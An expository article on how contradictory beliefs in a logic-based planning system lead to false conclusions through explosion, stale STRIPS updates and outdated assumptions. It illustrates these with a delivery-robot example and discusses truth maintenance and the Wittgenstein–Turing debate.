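# Contradictions in a planning system's beliefs: how they produce false conclusions, and how an agent can find and handle them

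## How a planning system reasons from its beliefs

A planning system is a program that works out which actions will lead from the present situation to a goal. One long-standing approach is to store sentences about the world, such as "the door is open", and have the program derive its plans from them by logic. These sentences are called the system's beliefs because the program treats them as true and reasons from them, without implying that it has a mind.

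Such a list can contradict itself, because people write some of the sentences, sensors supply others, and there may be nobody responsible for checking that they can all be true together. A contradiction can lead to far more than one wrong answer, because in ordinary logic a contradictory list entails any sentence at all. Logicians call this principle explosion.

Logic gives "contradiction" an exact meaning, so it is the natural place to start, even though many modern systems do not plan by explicit logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) notes that the products of machine learning typically bear no discernible relation to logic. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that a logical account helps people understand a reasoning problem even when the program that solves it works in some other way, a view the entry calls controversial.

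### A delivery robot with eight beliefs

A delivery robot waits in a corridor with a parcel. The recipient's room lies behind an automatic door. The robot's list holds eight beliefs:

1. If the badge reader is green, the door is open.
2. The reader is green.
3. If the night lock is on, the door is shut.
4. The night lock is on.
5. If the camera reports an open door, the door is open.
6. The camera reports an open door.
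7. If the door is open, driving through it delivers the parcel.
8. The battery is charged.

"Shut" means "not open", so belief 3 could equally read "if the night lock is on, the door is not open".

A sensible engineer might store any one of these beliefs. Beliefs 2, 4, 6 and 8 record readings from devices that are usually right. Belief 1 describes what the door does all day when someone holds a badge to the reader, and belief 3 describes what a night lock is for. Whoever wrote belief 1 was probably not thinking about the night lock, and whoever wrote belief 3 was probably not thinking about badge holders who stay late.

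Everyday rules nearly always leave out exceptions in this way. McCarthy's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, was the rule that turning the ignition key starts the car. The list of things that could keep the car from starting has no obvious end. Researchers call the difficulty of stating such rules the qualification problem.

A single observation can contradict a conclusion drawn from beliefs that an agent had little reason to doubt. Strass (2025), in *Inconsistency Handling*, a lecture at TU Dresden, starts from four beliefs: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, it comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. Together they imply that the bird is white, but it turns out to be black.

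### Models, entailment and consistency

In the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, Poole and Mackworth (2023) call the set of sentences that a system takes as true its *knowledge base*. They determine what follows from a knowledge base by considering every way the world could be, meaning every assignment of true or false to the basic statements. The robot's beliefs involve six basic statements: the reader is green, the door is open, the night lock is on, the camera reports an open door, driving through the door delivers the parcel, and the battery is charged. Each can be true or false, so there are 2⁶ = 64 ways the world could be.

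A *model* of a knowledge base is a way the world could be in which every sentence of the knowledge base is true. A knowledge base KB *entails* a sentence g, written KB ⊨ g, if g is true in every model of KB.

On their own, beliefs 1 and 2 entail "the door is open". The reader is green in all their models, and belief 1 rules out any world with a green reader and a shut door, so the door is open in every model. The battery is charged in some of their models and flat in others, so the two beliefs entail neither "the battery is charged" nor "the battery is flat", and a system with only these beliefs cannot tell which is true.

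A knowledge base is *consistent* if it has at least one model and *inconsistent*, or contradictory, if it has none. Strass instead calls a set of sentences consistent if one cannot derive both a sentence and its denial from it. The two definitions are equivalent in classical logic.

A knowledge base is *correct* if all its sentences are true of the actual world, meaning that the actual world is one of its models. This is a stricter requirement than consistency. Poole and Mackworth point out that whatever a knowledge base entails is true in all its models, so everything a correct knowledge base entails is true of the actual world.

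A correct knowledge base is always consistent, because the actual world is a model of it. A contradiction therefore proves that at least one stored sentence is false. Consistency does not prove that the sentences are true, since a consistent knowledge base may describe a world that does not exist. This matters for a program because it can in principle test its sentences against one another, but it has no separate access to the world its designer meant to describe. Its sensors only supply more sentences, which can also be part of a contradiction, as beliefs 2 and 6 show.

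### The "if … then" of classical logic

Four of the robot's beliefs are conditionals, and classical logic reads "if A then B" in a way that surprises most people who meet it for the first time. The conditional is false in one case only, when A is true and B is false:

| A | B | If A then B |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | **false** |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

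Philosophers call this definition the material conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Logic of Conditionals* traces it to the ancient Greek philosopher Philo of Megara, and reports the same definition in the modern logic of Frege and of Whitehead and Russell.

The last two rows are surprising because they make the whole conditional true whenever its first part is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Indicative Conditionals* gives one argument for accepting this. "If it's a square, it has four sides", said of a figure nobody has seen, is true whether the figure turns out to be a square, a rectangle or a triangle. Those outcomes correspond to the three rows marked "true". If the truth of the parts alone settles the truth of the conditional, then every conditional must be true in those rows. In the remaining row the conditional must be false, because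 otherwise the most basic rule of inference, from "if A then B" and A to B, would lead from truths to falsehoods.

The objections to the classical reading are also strong. Suppose someone says "if you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock", and you leave the wire alone. On the classical reading, the remark is true because you didn't touch the wire, even if the wire was dead. According to the entry, a worse problem arises with beliefs that people hold with less than certainty. A voter might think that the Republicans will probably lose and also reject the claim that they will double income tax if they win. Many people could reasonably hold both opinions, but the classical reading makes them grossly inconsistent, because it implies that a conditional is probably true whenever its first part is probably false.

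*In Defence of the Material Conditional* (Gheorghiu, 2026) replies that critics misunderstand the connective's purpose. The material conditional expresses a general pattern, "B whenever A", without implying that A causes B. For example, a storm follows whenever a barometer needle falls, although the needle does not cause the storm. A day on which the needle stays put does not refute this rule.

That reading suits the robot. Belief 1 has to stay true when the reader is red, and it does, whether the door is open or shut. The objection from uncertainty is also weaker here, because the robot's knowledge base only lists sentences, without degrees of confidence. A planner that reasoned with probabilities would need a different treatment. One odd result is that "the door is open" entails "if the door is shut, the building is on fire". This is harmless in a system that believes only that the door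 is open, because it never has the first part of the conditional and so can't draw the conclusion. But a system that also believes the door is shut can conclude that the building is on fire.

### Why the eight beliefs have no model

Beliefs 2, 4, 6 and 8 in the robot's list fix four of the six basic statements as true: the reader is green, the night lock is on, the camera reports an open door and the battery is charged. That leaves four of the 64 possible worlds, which differ only in whether the door is open and whether driving through it delivers the parcel.

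| The door is | Driving through it delivers the parcel | Beliefs that are false |
|---|---|---|
| open | yes | 3 |
| open | no | 3 and 7 |
| shut | yes | 1 and 5 |
| shut | no | 1 and 5 |

At least one belief is false in every row, so the eight beliefs have no model. In the two rows where the door is shut, belief 7 counts as true because its first part is false.

The first row of the table has the shortest list, but that doesn't show that belief 3 is false. The door may well be shut, in which case beliefs 1 and 5 are false. A reading could also be wrong. If the night lock is off, for example, belief 4 is false and all the rules can be kept.

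### Planning as deduction

The idea that a program could decide what to do by proving something is nearly as old as AI. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) proposed the "advice taker", a program that would draw conclusions from a list of premises and carry out an action whenever it deduced an imperative sentence telling it to. One of the paper's example problems is how to get to the airport, and the solution looks like a proof that certain actions will get someone there. Four decades later, *Concepts of Logical AI* (McCarthy, 2000) gave a similar description, in which an agent decides what to do by inferring that a course of action is appropriate to its goals.

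Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, showed how to do this with QA3, a theorem-proving program at the Stanford Research Institute. Green treats the world as passing through a series of states, and an action as a function that turns one state into the next. A sentence about an action then has the form

for every state s: if P(s), then Q(f(s)).

Here P is the precondition, which must hold before the action f, and Q is the effect, which holds afterwards. In Green's first example, an object is at point b. One sentence describes the result of pushing it from b to c, and another the result of pushing it from c to d. QA3 is asked whether there is a state in which the object is at d. A "yes" alone would be of little use to a robot, so QA3 records the state it constructs during the proof. Its answer, which serves as the plan, is the state that results from pushing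 the object from b to c and then from c to d.

Belief 7 fits the same form. Its precondition is an open door, its action is driving through, and its effect is a delivered parcel. QA3 proved its theorems by adding the denial of the goal to the stored sentences and looking for a contradiction. Applied to the robot, the method runs as follows:

1. Assume that the parcel is delivered in no state at all.
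2. By belief 7, driving through an open door delivers the parcel. So the door is not open now.
3. By belief 1, a green reader means an open door. So the reader is not green.
4. By belief 2, the reader is green. This contradicts step 3, so the assumption in step 1 has to go.

There is therefore a state in which the parcel is delivered, and step 2 shows that it can be reached by driving through the door. The proof uses only beliefs 1, 2 and 7. The search does not require the program to consider beliefs 3 and 4, which entail that the door is shut. The method also assumes that the stored sentences were consistent before the denial of the goal was added. If they were not, the contradiction in step 4 shows nothing about the goal.

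Green's encoding took a lot of computation to run. Raphael's *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables* (1970) lists as a major disadvantage that the program had to re-establish every unchanged and irrelevant fact after each action. The planner STRIPS, which the institute's robot Shakey used, stores each action more compactly, as a set of preconditions and a set of effects, and treats anything not listed in the effects as unchanged. In Poole and Mackworth's delivery-robot example, the preconditions for picking up coffee are that the robot is at the coffee shop and is not already holding coffee, and the only effect is that it has coffee.

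The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a planning problem as a set of such actions, an initial situation and a goal. The task is to find a sequence of actions that leads from the initial situation to the goal. Whatever the notation, the planner needs to know whether each action's preconditions hold. Our robot cannot check the door directly, so it has to derive "the door is open" from beliefs 1 and 2, or from 5 and 6.

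### Three ways to reach a false conclusion

A robot that drives into a shut door has gone wrong somewhere, but the collision alone does not reveal where.

A planning system's beliefs can be consistent even when some of them are false. Without beliefs 3 and 4, the remaining six are consistent and imply that the door is open and that driving through it delivers the parcel. But if the door's motor has failed and the camera software has mistaken a glass panel for an open doorway, the door is shut and beliefs 1 and 5 are false. The plan then fails, although every step of its derivation was valid.

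Green expected such errors, and wrote that descriptions of the real world "are at best only approximations". A robot that pushes a box cannot predict exactly where the box will stop, because the floor is uneven, the bumper slips and the robot does not know how the box's weight is distributed. Green's remedy was feedback, in which the robot pushes the box, backs up, looks, compares the box's position with the predicted one, and plans again from what its sensors now show. Green saw an advantage in this, because a robot that checks its results can work with simpler and less accurate sentences.

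The rules of inference may be faulty instead. Poole and Mackworth call a proof procedure *sound* if the knowledge base entails everything the procedure derives from it. A procedure is *complete* if it can derive everything the knowledge base entails. Real programs may be neither sound nor complete. Suppose that, during the day, the reader is red and the night lock is off. The robot stores these two facts with beliefs 1 and 3. All four sentences are true, but they don't determine whether the door is open or shut.

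Suppose a programming error lets the robot infer "not B" from "if A then B" and "not A". From belief 3 and "the night lock is off", it derives that the door is not shut, and it drives into a door that is closed but not locked. From belief 1 and "the reader is not green", it derives by the same rule that the door is shut. So a program can derive a sentence and its denial from consistent beliefs. Such a pair of results points to a contradiction among the beliefs only if the inference rules are sound.

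The original eight beliefs lead to a false conclusion even without a programming error. A sound procedure derives from beliefs 1 and 2 that the door is open, and from beliefs 3 and 4 that it is shut. Both derivations are valid, but one of the conclusions must be false. Feedback helps less here than it did with Green's box, because the beliefs give no single prediction about the door for the robot to compare with what it finds. Soundness does not protect the robot either, because it guarantees only that whatever the procedure derives is true in every model of the knowledge base, and this knowledge base has no models.

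## Why a contradiction lets a planner prove anything

The robot's beliefs conflict only about the door. Belief 8 is that the battery is charged, and none of the other seven beliefs is about the battery. The robot can still prove from those seven that the battery is flat.

### Deriving a flat battery

Take "flat" to mean "not charged". The proof has four lines:

1. The door is open (from beliefs 1 and 2).
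2. The door is open or the battery is flat (from line 1).
3. The door is not open (from beliefs 3 and 4).
4. The battery is flat (from lines 2 and 3).

Line 2 follows because an "or" sentence is true whenever at least one of its parts is true. If the door is open, then "the door is open or the battery is flat" is true whether or not the battery is flat. Line 4 follows by elimination, a step logicians call disjunctive syllogism. If the keys are in the coat or the car, and they aren't in the coat, then they are in the car.

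Each step is valid, and people use both kinds every day, but combining them here causes a problem. The robot's only reason to believe line 2 was that the door was open, and line 3 contradicts that. A person would probably drop line 2 at that point. Classical logic doesn't allow this, because a sentence that follows from some premises also follows from those premises plus any others.

The proof still works if any other sentence, such as "the building is on fire", replaces "the battery is flat" in lines 2 and 4. Basu and Roy (2025), in *Generalized Explosion Principles*, write the general rule as {α, ¬α} ⊢ β, which means that any sentence β can be derived from a sentence α and its denial ¬α. The rule is called explosion, or traditionally *ex contradictione quodlibet*, Latin for "from a contradiction, anything". Paraconsistent logics reject explosion, so they have to block at least one step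 of the proof.

### The same result without a derivation

Explosion also follows directly from the definition of entailment as truth in every model. The robot's beliefs would fail to entail "the battery is flat" only if they had a model in which the battery is charged. The eight beliefs have no models, so they entail that the battery is flat.

In logic, a claim about every member of an empty collection is true because no member can refute it. Suppose a depot manager says that every parcel in an empty van is fragile. Only a sturdy parcel in the van could make the claim false, and there isn't one. The claim that every parcel in the van is sturdy is also true, since the van contains no fragile parcel.

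Basu and Roy point out that the derivation and the missing models are different explanations, and that in some logical systems one holds without the other. In classical propositional logic, which the robot uses, they always agree, because the sentences one can derive are exactly the sentences that the premises entail. In a running program, though, the beliefs entail every sentence as soon as the last of the conflicting sentences enters the list, but deriving any particular sentence takes steps that the program may never perform.

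Having many sound beliefs does not protect a planner from the effects of a contradiction. Adding a sentence to a knowledge base can rule out models but can never create one, so if four sentences among a million cannot all be true together, the whole million have no model.

### Every plan passes the test

A planner like Green's accepts a plan when it can prove that the plan reaches the goal. If "standing still delivers the parcel" replaces "the battery is flat" in the four-line proof, the planner can prove that the robot need not move. Other substitutions let it prove that returning to the depot delivers the parcel, and that no plan delivers it.

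When the robot's beliefs contradict each other, it can prove that any plan works, so a proof no longer separates the plans that work from the ones that don't. Which plan it chooses then depends on how it searches. It may take the first plan it tests. If it looks for the provable plan that takes the least effort, it will probably stand still. If it first checks whether the task is possible, it may find a proof that it isn't and report failure.

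Safety checks that rely on proof fail in the same way. Suppose an engineer requires the robot to prove, before it moves, that its plan will not damage the door. Because its beliefs contradict each other, the robot can prove this about every plan, including one that rams the door at full speed. If the engineer instead forbids any plan that the robot can prove harmful, that rule forbids every plan, including standing still.

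Suppose a program that searches as Green's QA3 did is asked whether standing still delivers the parcel. It first assumes that standing still does not deliver the parcel. It then derives that the door is both open and not open, and answers "yes", although the contradiction does not depend on the assumption. This is a *vacuous proof*, which succeeds only because the premises contradict one another and would succeed for any conclusion. The proof that driving through the door delivers the parcel is not vacuous, because it needs only beliefs 1, 2 and 7, which are consistent, though they may be false.

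The kind of proof used can't be determined from the conclusion alone. *Formalizing common sense reasoning for scalable inconsistency-robust information integration using Direct Logic* (Hewitt, 2008) illustrates explosion with the rules from Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*, under which sane airmen have to fly missions and anyone who flies them is crazy. Hewitt writes the rules as seven sentences, including that the airman Yossarian is sane. Together they imply that Yossarian both flies and doesn't fly. Hewitt then adds that the moon has no obligation to fly, and infers by classical logic that the moon flies an aircraft.

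The proof that the moon flies an aircraft doesn't need the contradiction. Under one rule, anything that neither flies nor has to fly is sane, and under another, anything sane has to fly. The moon does not have to fly. If it also did not fly, it would be sane and would therefore have to fly. This is impossible, so the moon flies. The three premises are consistent, and the absurd result shows only that at least one of them is false of the moon. Proving the true conclusion, that the moon does *not* fly an aircraft, does require the contradiction about Yossarian, so that proof is vacuous.

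With three premises, a reader can check this by hand. Hewitt worries about large information systems, where derivations can be arbitrarily convoluted, and sees no practical way to test whether a given derivation used inconsistent information.

### Why a program does not conclude everything

No program could write down every sentence that a contradictory knowledge base entails, because there are infinitely many. Real programs answer particular questions in a limited time, and many work backwards from the question. To prove a sentence, such a program first looks for it in the knowledge base. If it isn't there, the program looks for a conditional whose "then" part is that sentence, and tries to prove the "if" part.

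To answer whether the battery is charged, the robot finds belief 8 and stops. It doesn't use beliefs 1 to 6, so its answer is as reliable as the battery gauge. To answer whether driving through the door delivers the parcel, it starts with belief 7, which leads it to check whether the door is open. For that it goes to belief 1 and then belief 2. It answers "yes" without detecting that its beliefs about the door conflict, but the answer depends on one side of that conflict.

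When the robot is asked whether the battery is flat, it finds neither a belief that says so nor a conditional with that conclusion, so it gives up. This search is incomplete because it misses something that the beliefs entail. Incompleteness is normally a defect, since it can make a planner overlook a plan that works, but here it stops the robot from using the contradiction about the door to conclude that the battery is flat.

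The planner does not resolve the contradiction, so the robot's action can depend on which question it tries to answer. A robot that tries to prove the door is open succeeds using beliefs 1 and 2 and drives, while one that tries to prove the door is shut succeeds using beliefs 3 and 4 and stays where it is. The order of the list can matter too. If the robot stops at the first rule that determines the state of the door, it uses belief 1 and concludes that the door is open. If someone moves belief 3 to the top of the list, the same program with the same eight beliefs concludes that the door is shut.

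One might hope to avoid explosion by allowing only short proofs. The robot's beliefs show why this is unreliable. Let the program search as QA3 did, and count one step whenever it combines two sentences into a third or finds that two sentences clash. The shortest proofs are then:

| What the program proves | Beliefs used | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| The battery is charged | 8 | 1 |
| Driving through the door delivers the parcel | 1, 2, 7 | 3 |
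| The battery is flat | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 |

A limit of two steps keeps the robot from reaching the absurd conclusion about the battery, but also from finding its plan. A limit of three steps allows both. Extra computing time can therefore make such a program's answers worse. If its beliefs were all true, a longer search could add only true conclusions.

Limited search helps explain how SUMO, a large public knowledge base of general concepts, could be useful while it held hidden contradictions. Hewitt notes that the economy depends on large software systems with tens of thousands of known inconsistencies, usually called bugs. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that a theorem prover can tolerate contradictions, because a prover works out the logical consequences of its stored sentences, while most software does not do this with its own documentation and code.

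### Entailment and inference

A philosopher might object that explosion is harmless even for a reasoner with unlimited time. The beliefs entail that the battery is flat, but that doesn't mean anyone should believe it. Gilbert Harman's *Change in View* (1986) distinguishes what a set of beliefs entails from what a person ought to infer. Entailment is a relation between sentences, whereas inference changes what someone believes. When a person's beliefs entail something that conflicts with the evidence, the sensible response may be to give up one of them.

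Sgaravatti (2025) uses this distinction in *Explosion and Reasoning* to defend explosion against a well-known argument. Niels Bohr's theory of the atom was inconsistent, yet physicists did not infer every possible claim about electrons from it, and they would have been wrong to do so. Some logicians conclude from this that the correct logic cannot be explosive. The philosophers Caret and Pinder have defended a more careful version of the argument, which assumes that people have at least some reason to believe whatever their beliefs entail, even if other considerations can outweigh it. If explosion were valid, anyone with inconsistent beliefs would have some reason to believe that the moon is made of cheese.

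Sgaravatti doubts the principle about reasons. The principle implies that merely holding a belief gives a person some reason to hold it, and that such reasons extend to every consequence, even one nobody has noticed. Harman accepted something like the first claim but not the second.

Sgaravatti also argues that even if such reasons existed, they would be useless. To infer something by explosion, a thinker has to grasp, at least roughly, how the premises lead to the conclusion. The thinker can then see that the same steps would have led to the opposite conclusion just as easily. Philosophers call a belief *safe* if the method behind it could not easily have produced a false one, and a belief based on explosion is never safe. Sgaravatti calls reasons of this kind "inert" because trying to use them defeats them.

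None of this requires people to have consistent beliefs. Someone who writes a long book may reasonably believe every sentence in it and also believe that it contains a mistake somewhere. Philosophers call this the preface paradox. The writer's beliefs cannot all be true, but dropping any one of them might mean giving up something very likely true.

The argument fits a program less well than a person, because it depends on the reasoner noticing the role of the contradiction. Sgaravatti considers a thinker whose reasoning is too complex for them to notice this, and sets the case aside. From that thinker's point of view, the conclusion followed validly from justified beliefs, so it is not absurd to say that they had a reason for it. Setting the case aside is fair in a defence of explosion as a law of logic, but this is the normal case for a theorem prover. The prover applies rules to the forms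 of sentences, and unless someone has added a further check, it does not detect that it could equally have derived the opposite conclusion. McCarthy's advice taker was meant to act on its deductions without separately deciding whether to accept them.

So Harman's distinction is correct, but a designer has to build it into the program as a rule about which provable sentences it may adopt. The rule could be a principle Sgaravatti describes, that people have reason to believe the consequences of any *consistent* subset of their beliefs. This rules out the conclusion that the robot's battery is flat, because no consistent subset of its eight beliefs entails it. But the robot still has a reason to believe that the door is open and a reason to believe that it is shut.

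The rule also has a loophole if the robot stores its conclusions. Beliefs 1 and 2 are consistent and entail "the door is open or the battery is flat". Beliefs 3 and 4 are consistent and entail "the door is not open". If the robot adds both conclusions to its list of beliefs, it can use them together, because they are consistent with each other, and conclude that the battery is flat. To close the loophole, the program has to trace each conclusion back to the original beliefs.

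### Wittgenstein, Turing and the falling bridge

Alan Turing pointed out a similar loophole in 1939, while attending Ludwig Wittgenstein's lectures at Cambridge. Their argument appears in *Wittgenstein's Lectures on the Foundations of Mathematics, Cambridge, 1939*, which Cora Diamond edited from notes by four listeners.

*Contradictions and falling bridges* (Matthíasson, 2020) follows the argument between Wittgenstein and Turing through several lectures. Wittgenstein discussed a man who says "I am lying". If the man is lying, then he is not, and if he is not, then he is. Wittgenstein responded, "Well, so what?" Turing replied that people usually treat a contradiction as a sign that they have done something wrong, but that in this case they cannot find the mistake.

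Turing then gave the example of clerks who receive a system of calculation and use it to build a bridge. The bridge falls down, and somebody finds a contradiction in the system. Wittgenstein thought the bridge could fall only if the builders had a law of nature wrong or someone had made a mistake in the calculation. "If a contradiction may lead you into trouble, so may anything," he said. Turing thought that the system itself could be at fault. Bertrand Russell had found a contradiction, known as Russell's paradox, in Gottlob Frege's logical foundation for arithmetic. Turing said that a person who multiplied in Frege's symbolism could use the paradox to get a wrong answer.

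Wittgenstein proposed drawing no conclusions from a contradiction. Turing replied that one could still reach any conclusion without going through the contradiction. *Wittgenstein and FOM*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, explains that one uses not-p to prove "if p then q", proves p separately, and then concludes q. In the robot's case, "the door is not open" entails "if the door is open, the battery is flat", because a material conditional is true whenever its first part is false. Beliefs 1 and 2 entail that the door is open, so the robot can conclude that the battery is flat. A program instructed to stop at a line reading "the door is open and not open" would carry on, because the proof contains no such line.

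The philosopher Charles Chihara sided with Turing, arguing that engineers with accurate data who make no slips could still get a false result if their logical system is unsound. Matthíasson defends Wittgenstein, arguing that if the engineers have agreed not to let just anything follow from a contradiction, an arbitrary conclusion breaks their rules, and a careful recheck will find the mistake. If they instead derive both that force equals mass times acceleration and that it does not, Matthíasson argues that the false statement causes the trouble, and that it would cause the same trouble in a consistent system.

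Vanrie (2024), in *Not a difference of opinion*, argues that Turing wavered between predicting what would happen and making a point about logic. The two are easier to distinguish in the robot's case. Its contradictory beliefs logically entail every sentence, but whether it hits the door depends on where the door is, which queries the program runs and how long it searches.

Wittgenstein was right about the most likely accident, since the robot can drive into a shut door if belief 1 is false, even when its beliefs are consistent. A contradiction also does no damage if no proof reaches it. *Wittgenstein, Peirce, and paradoxes of mathematical proof* (2022) defends the more general view that hidden contradictions do not threaten the use of a formal system if the people using it cannot reach them. However, a program given more computing time may reach contradictions that it could not reach before.

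Turing was right about a system that follows its rules mechanically. Matthíasson's defence assumes that the engineers have given up explosion, the principle that anything follows from a contradiction, but a classical theorem prover still allows it. An engineer who rechecks the prover's proof that the battery is flat will find every step valid. Wittgenstein himself, in a later lecture, called a calculus with this principle useless, if it counts as a calculus at all.

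The false beliefs alone do not produce all the false conclusions. Suppose the door is shut, so beliefs 1 and 5 are false and the other six are true. Without beliefs 3 and 4, the robot wrongly concludes that the door is open but cannot conclude that the battery is flat. Adding beliefs 3 and 4, which are both true, lets it prove every falsehood, including that the battery is flat.

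## How contradictions arise when the world changes during a plan

Each of the robot's eight beliefs may have been sensible when the robot stored it. Suppose that at 5:55 p.m. the reader is green, the camera shows an open door and the night lock is off. The robot stores the readings from the reader and the camera. At 6:00 the night lock comes on, the reader turns red and the door shuts. The robot receives a message about the lock and adds belief 4, but it does not check the reader or the camera again. All four of its rules are true and each reading was true when the robot took it, but the list is contradictory because the readings describe two different times.

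Dating the sentences, as Green's encoding does, would prevent this, because "the reader is green in state 1" and "the reader is red in state 2" can both be true. STRIPS keeps a single undated list of sentences about the present to avoid the extra computation Green's encoding needs, so it has to remove sentences when they stop being true.

### Adding and deleting sentences

Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, allowed the planner's description of the world to be any collection of logical formulas. McCarthy (1985), in *Formalization of STRIPS in Situation Calculus*, describes how the program updates it. Each action has a precondition, a delete list and an add list. If the precondition holds, the program removes the sentences on the delete list, inserts those on the add list and leaves everything else alone:

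new list = (old list − deletions) ∪ additions.

In McCarthy's example, the stored sentences only state which block is on what. When a block is moved, the system deletes the sentence that gives its old position and adds one that gives its new position. This method works well here because removing one sentence never affects whether another is true.

Planners also have a reason to store sentences that are not independent. Nils Nilsson, one of the designers of STRIPS, suggested to McCarthy that a program might store a fact such as "nothing is on block x" rather than work it out again after every move. That fact follows from where all the blocks are, and storing such consequences can cause trouble.

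Suppose the robot can switch on the night lock itself, and that doing so turns the reader red. Before the action, its list contains beliefs 1 and 3 (a green reader means an open door, and a night lock that is on means a shut one), together with "the reader is green" and "the night lock is off". The designer describes the action as follows:

- Precondition: the night lock is off.
- Delete: "the night lock is off", "the reader is green".
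- Add: "the night lock is on", "the reader is not green".

After the action, the list is consistent and correctly entails that the door is shut. Suppose the robot had derived "the door is open" before acting and stored it to save time. The delete list does not include that sentence, so the sentence stays. The new list then contains "the door is open" and also entails that the door is shut, so it has no model.

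The stored sentence was true when the robot added it, and the list already entailed it. Vladimir Lifschitz pointed out this weakness in his 1987 paper *On the Semantics of STRIPS*. As McCarthy summarises it, adding true sentences to a working STRIPS system's list can make the system unstable, because an action may make a sentence false without deleting it. McCarthy regarded this as a defect of any system that updates its list by means other than deduction.

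The designer could add "the door is open" to the delete list, but the robot may also have stored consequences of that belief, such as "the door is open or the battery is flat". If that sentence is not deleted, the updated list entails that the battery is flat, which contradicts belief 8. A list of beliefs has infinitely many consequences, so no designer can name them all in advance.

An outdated consequence can be false without contradicting any other belief. If the robot has stored "driving through the door delivers the parcel", that sentence also stays in the list after the action, although it is now false. Belief 7 only describes what happens when the door is open, so nothing in the list conflicts with the false sentence, and no consistency check will find the error.

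Lifschitz also worked out conditions under which the method is safe. They rely on the notion of an atomic sentence, which is a basic statement without "not", "or" or "if". Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, restate the conditions for a planner whose actions add and delete only atomic sentences:

- The action is possible in every state where its precondition is true.
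- Any atomic sentence that was true before the action and is not on the delete list is still true afterwards.
- Every sentence on the add list is true afterwards.

Lifschitz's conditions allow an action to add a sentence that is not atomic only if the sentence is a tautology, meaning that it is true in every possible state. They rule out adding "The door is open or the battery is flat," for example. *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*, a computer-checked proof, shows that if these conditions hold and the initial list is true of the initial state, then every plan the system accepts can be carried out, and the final list is true of the resulting state.

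A list of only atomic sentences cannot contradict itself, because it always has a model in which those sentences are true and all other atomic sentences are false. Abdulaziz and Lammich interpret such a list as describing that model. The list can still be wrong. If a program treats "open" and "shut" as unrelated labels, and an action adds "the door is shut" without deleting "the door is open", the list will contain both. McCarthy notes that sentences in such a system can be logically consistent even when their intended meanings conflict.

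Restricting the list also excludes rules such as belief 3, so the designer has to build their effects into each action. Some later planners keep the rules and separate basic facts from derived ones. *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024), a survey chapter, describes a two-step update in which the program first changes the basic facts as STRIPS would, then applies permanent rules to infer the derived facts. The robot's program would first update the facts about the reader and the lock, then use them to infer the state of the door. No old conclusion about the door could remain, because the program would replace it with a newly inferred one.

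### Recording the reasons for a belief

STRIPS was built on the assumption that only the planned actions change the world. In a real corridor, other people use the door, and no delete list covers what they do. A program can cope with some of these changes if it records why it holds each belief.

Jon Doyle developed this idea at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1970s. McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, describes Doyle's *truth maintenance system* as an independent module that looks after the beliefs of a problem-solving program. The program draws conclusions, and the module records the reasons for each one. For the robot, it would work like this:

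1. The robot derives "the door is open" from beliefs 1 and 2, and the module records those two beliefs as the reasons.
2. The robot uses this conclusion and belief 7 to derive that driving through the door delivers the parcel. The module records those reasons too.
3. The reader turns red, and a new sensor reading replaces belief 2.
4. The module withdraws "the door is open", because one of its reasons has gone. It then withdraws the conclusion about the parcel, which depended on it.

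If the module had also recorded beliefs 5 and 6 as a separate reason to think the door was open, both conclusions would remain until the camera's report changed. Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, stresses that the program can update its beliefs piece by piece in this way instead of starting again. The records also show which assumptions support each belief, which helps a program that must choose an assumption to give up.

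A truth maintenance system automatically withdraws a derived belief when the recorded reasons for it fail. It can't do this for an assumption, which is a belief held without a recorded reason. Sensor readings and the rules a designer writes usually count as assumptions, so all eight of the robot's beliefs are assumptions. The system would record reasons for both "the door is open" and "the door is shut", and it would withdraw neither, because all those reasons are still on the list.

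*An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (Wray and Laird, 2011) explains why an agent that has to act cannot easily avoid assumptions. The agent needs them to remember where it last saw an aircraft after the aircraft leaves the radar. It also needs them to count, because each new total replaces the one it was computed from. If the old total were the recorded reason for the new one, removing the old total would remove the new one as well. An agent may also need to suppose something for the sake of argument.

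A language model that works from its own written notes faces the same risk if nothing removes a note when the facts behind it change.

### When a subtask keeps an outdated assumption

Wray and Laird studied the problem in agents that divide a task into subtasks. An agent flying to Miami, for example, may have the subtask of turning to a particular heading. In the systems they discuss, each subtask has its own store of beliefs, which the agent deletes when the subtask ends. Reasoning in a subtask also uses beliefs from the levels above it, which can change at any time. When they change, truth maintenance withdraws the subtask's beliefs that were derived from them but leaves its assumptions in place.

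The study is older than its 2011 date. Its most recent references are from 2002, and Wray and Laird presented parts of it at a conference in 1998. It concerns Soar, an architecture for building agents out of if-then rules. The architecture is the fixed machinery that runs an agent's rules, whatever the task.

In Wray and Laird's first example, a simulated gripper has to build a tower with block 1 on block 2 and block 2 on block 3. It needs to put block 2 on the table to reach block 3. The "put down" subtask finds a free location and stores the assumption that it is empty. Then someone moves block 3 into that location. The agent still has the assumption, so it tries to put block 2 there, although it also has the knowledge that blocks should not go in occupied places. Wray and Laird concede that the example may look contrived, but report that it arose in an experimental system.

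The other example comes from TacAir-Soar, in which agents fly simulated military aircraft. These agents' knowledge covers more than 450 subtasks, sometimes nested more than ten deep. When an agent intercepts enemy aircraft and its orders allow deadly force, it attacks defensively if the enemy has more planes and offensively otherwise. To count the planes, the agent must judge which ones are relevant, since civilian aircraft should be excluded, so it stores the total as an assumption.

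Suppose an agent counts three enemy planes and two friendly ones, and chooses a defensive attack. One enemy plane then flees. The sides are now equal, so the agent's rules call for an offensive attack, but its stored count of enemy planes is still three. The agent continues the defensive attack, while friendly pilots may be acting on the expectation that it has switched. Wray and Laird give this as a hypothetical example.

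In both examples, the contradiction causes harm because the agent acts on the outdated belief, much as the robot drives at a shut door if its search happens to reach beliefs 1 and 2. The agent does not derive arbitrary conclusions in either example.

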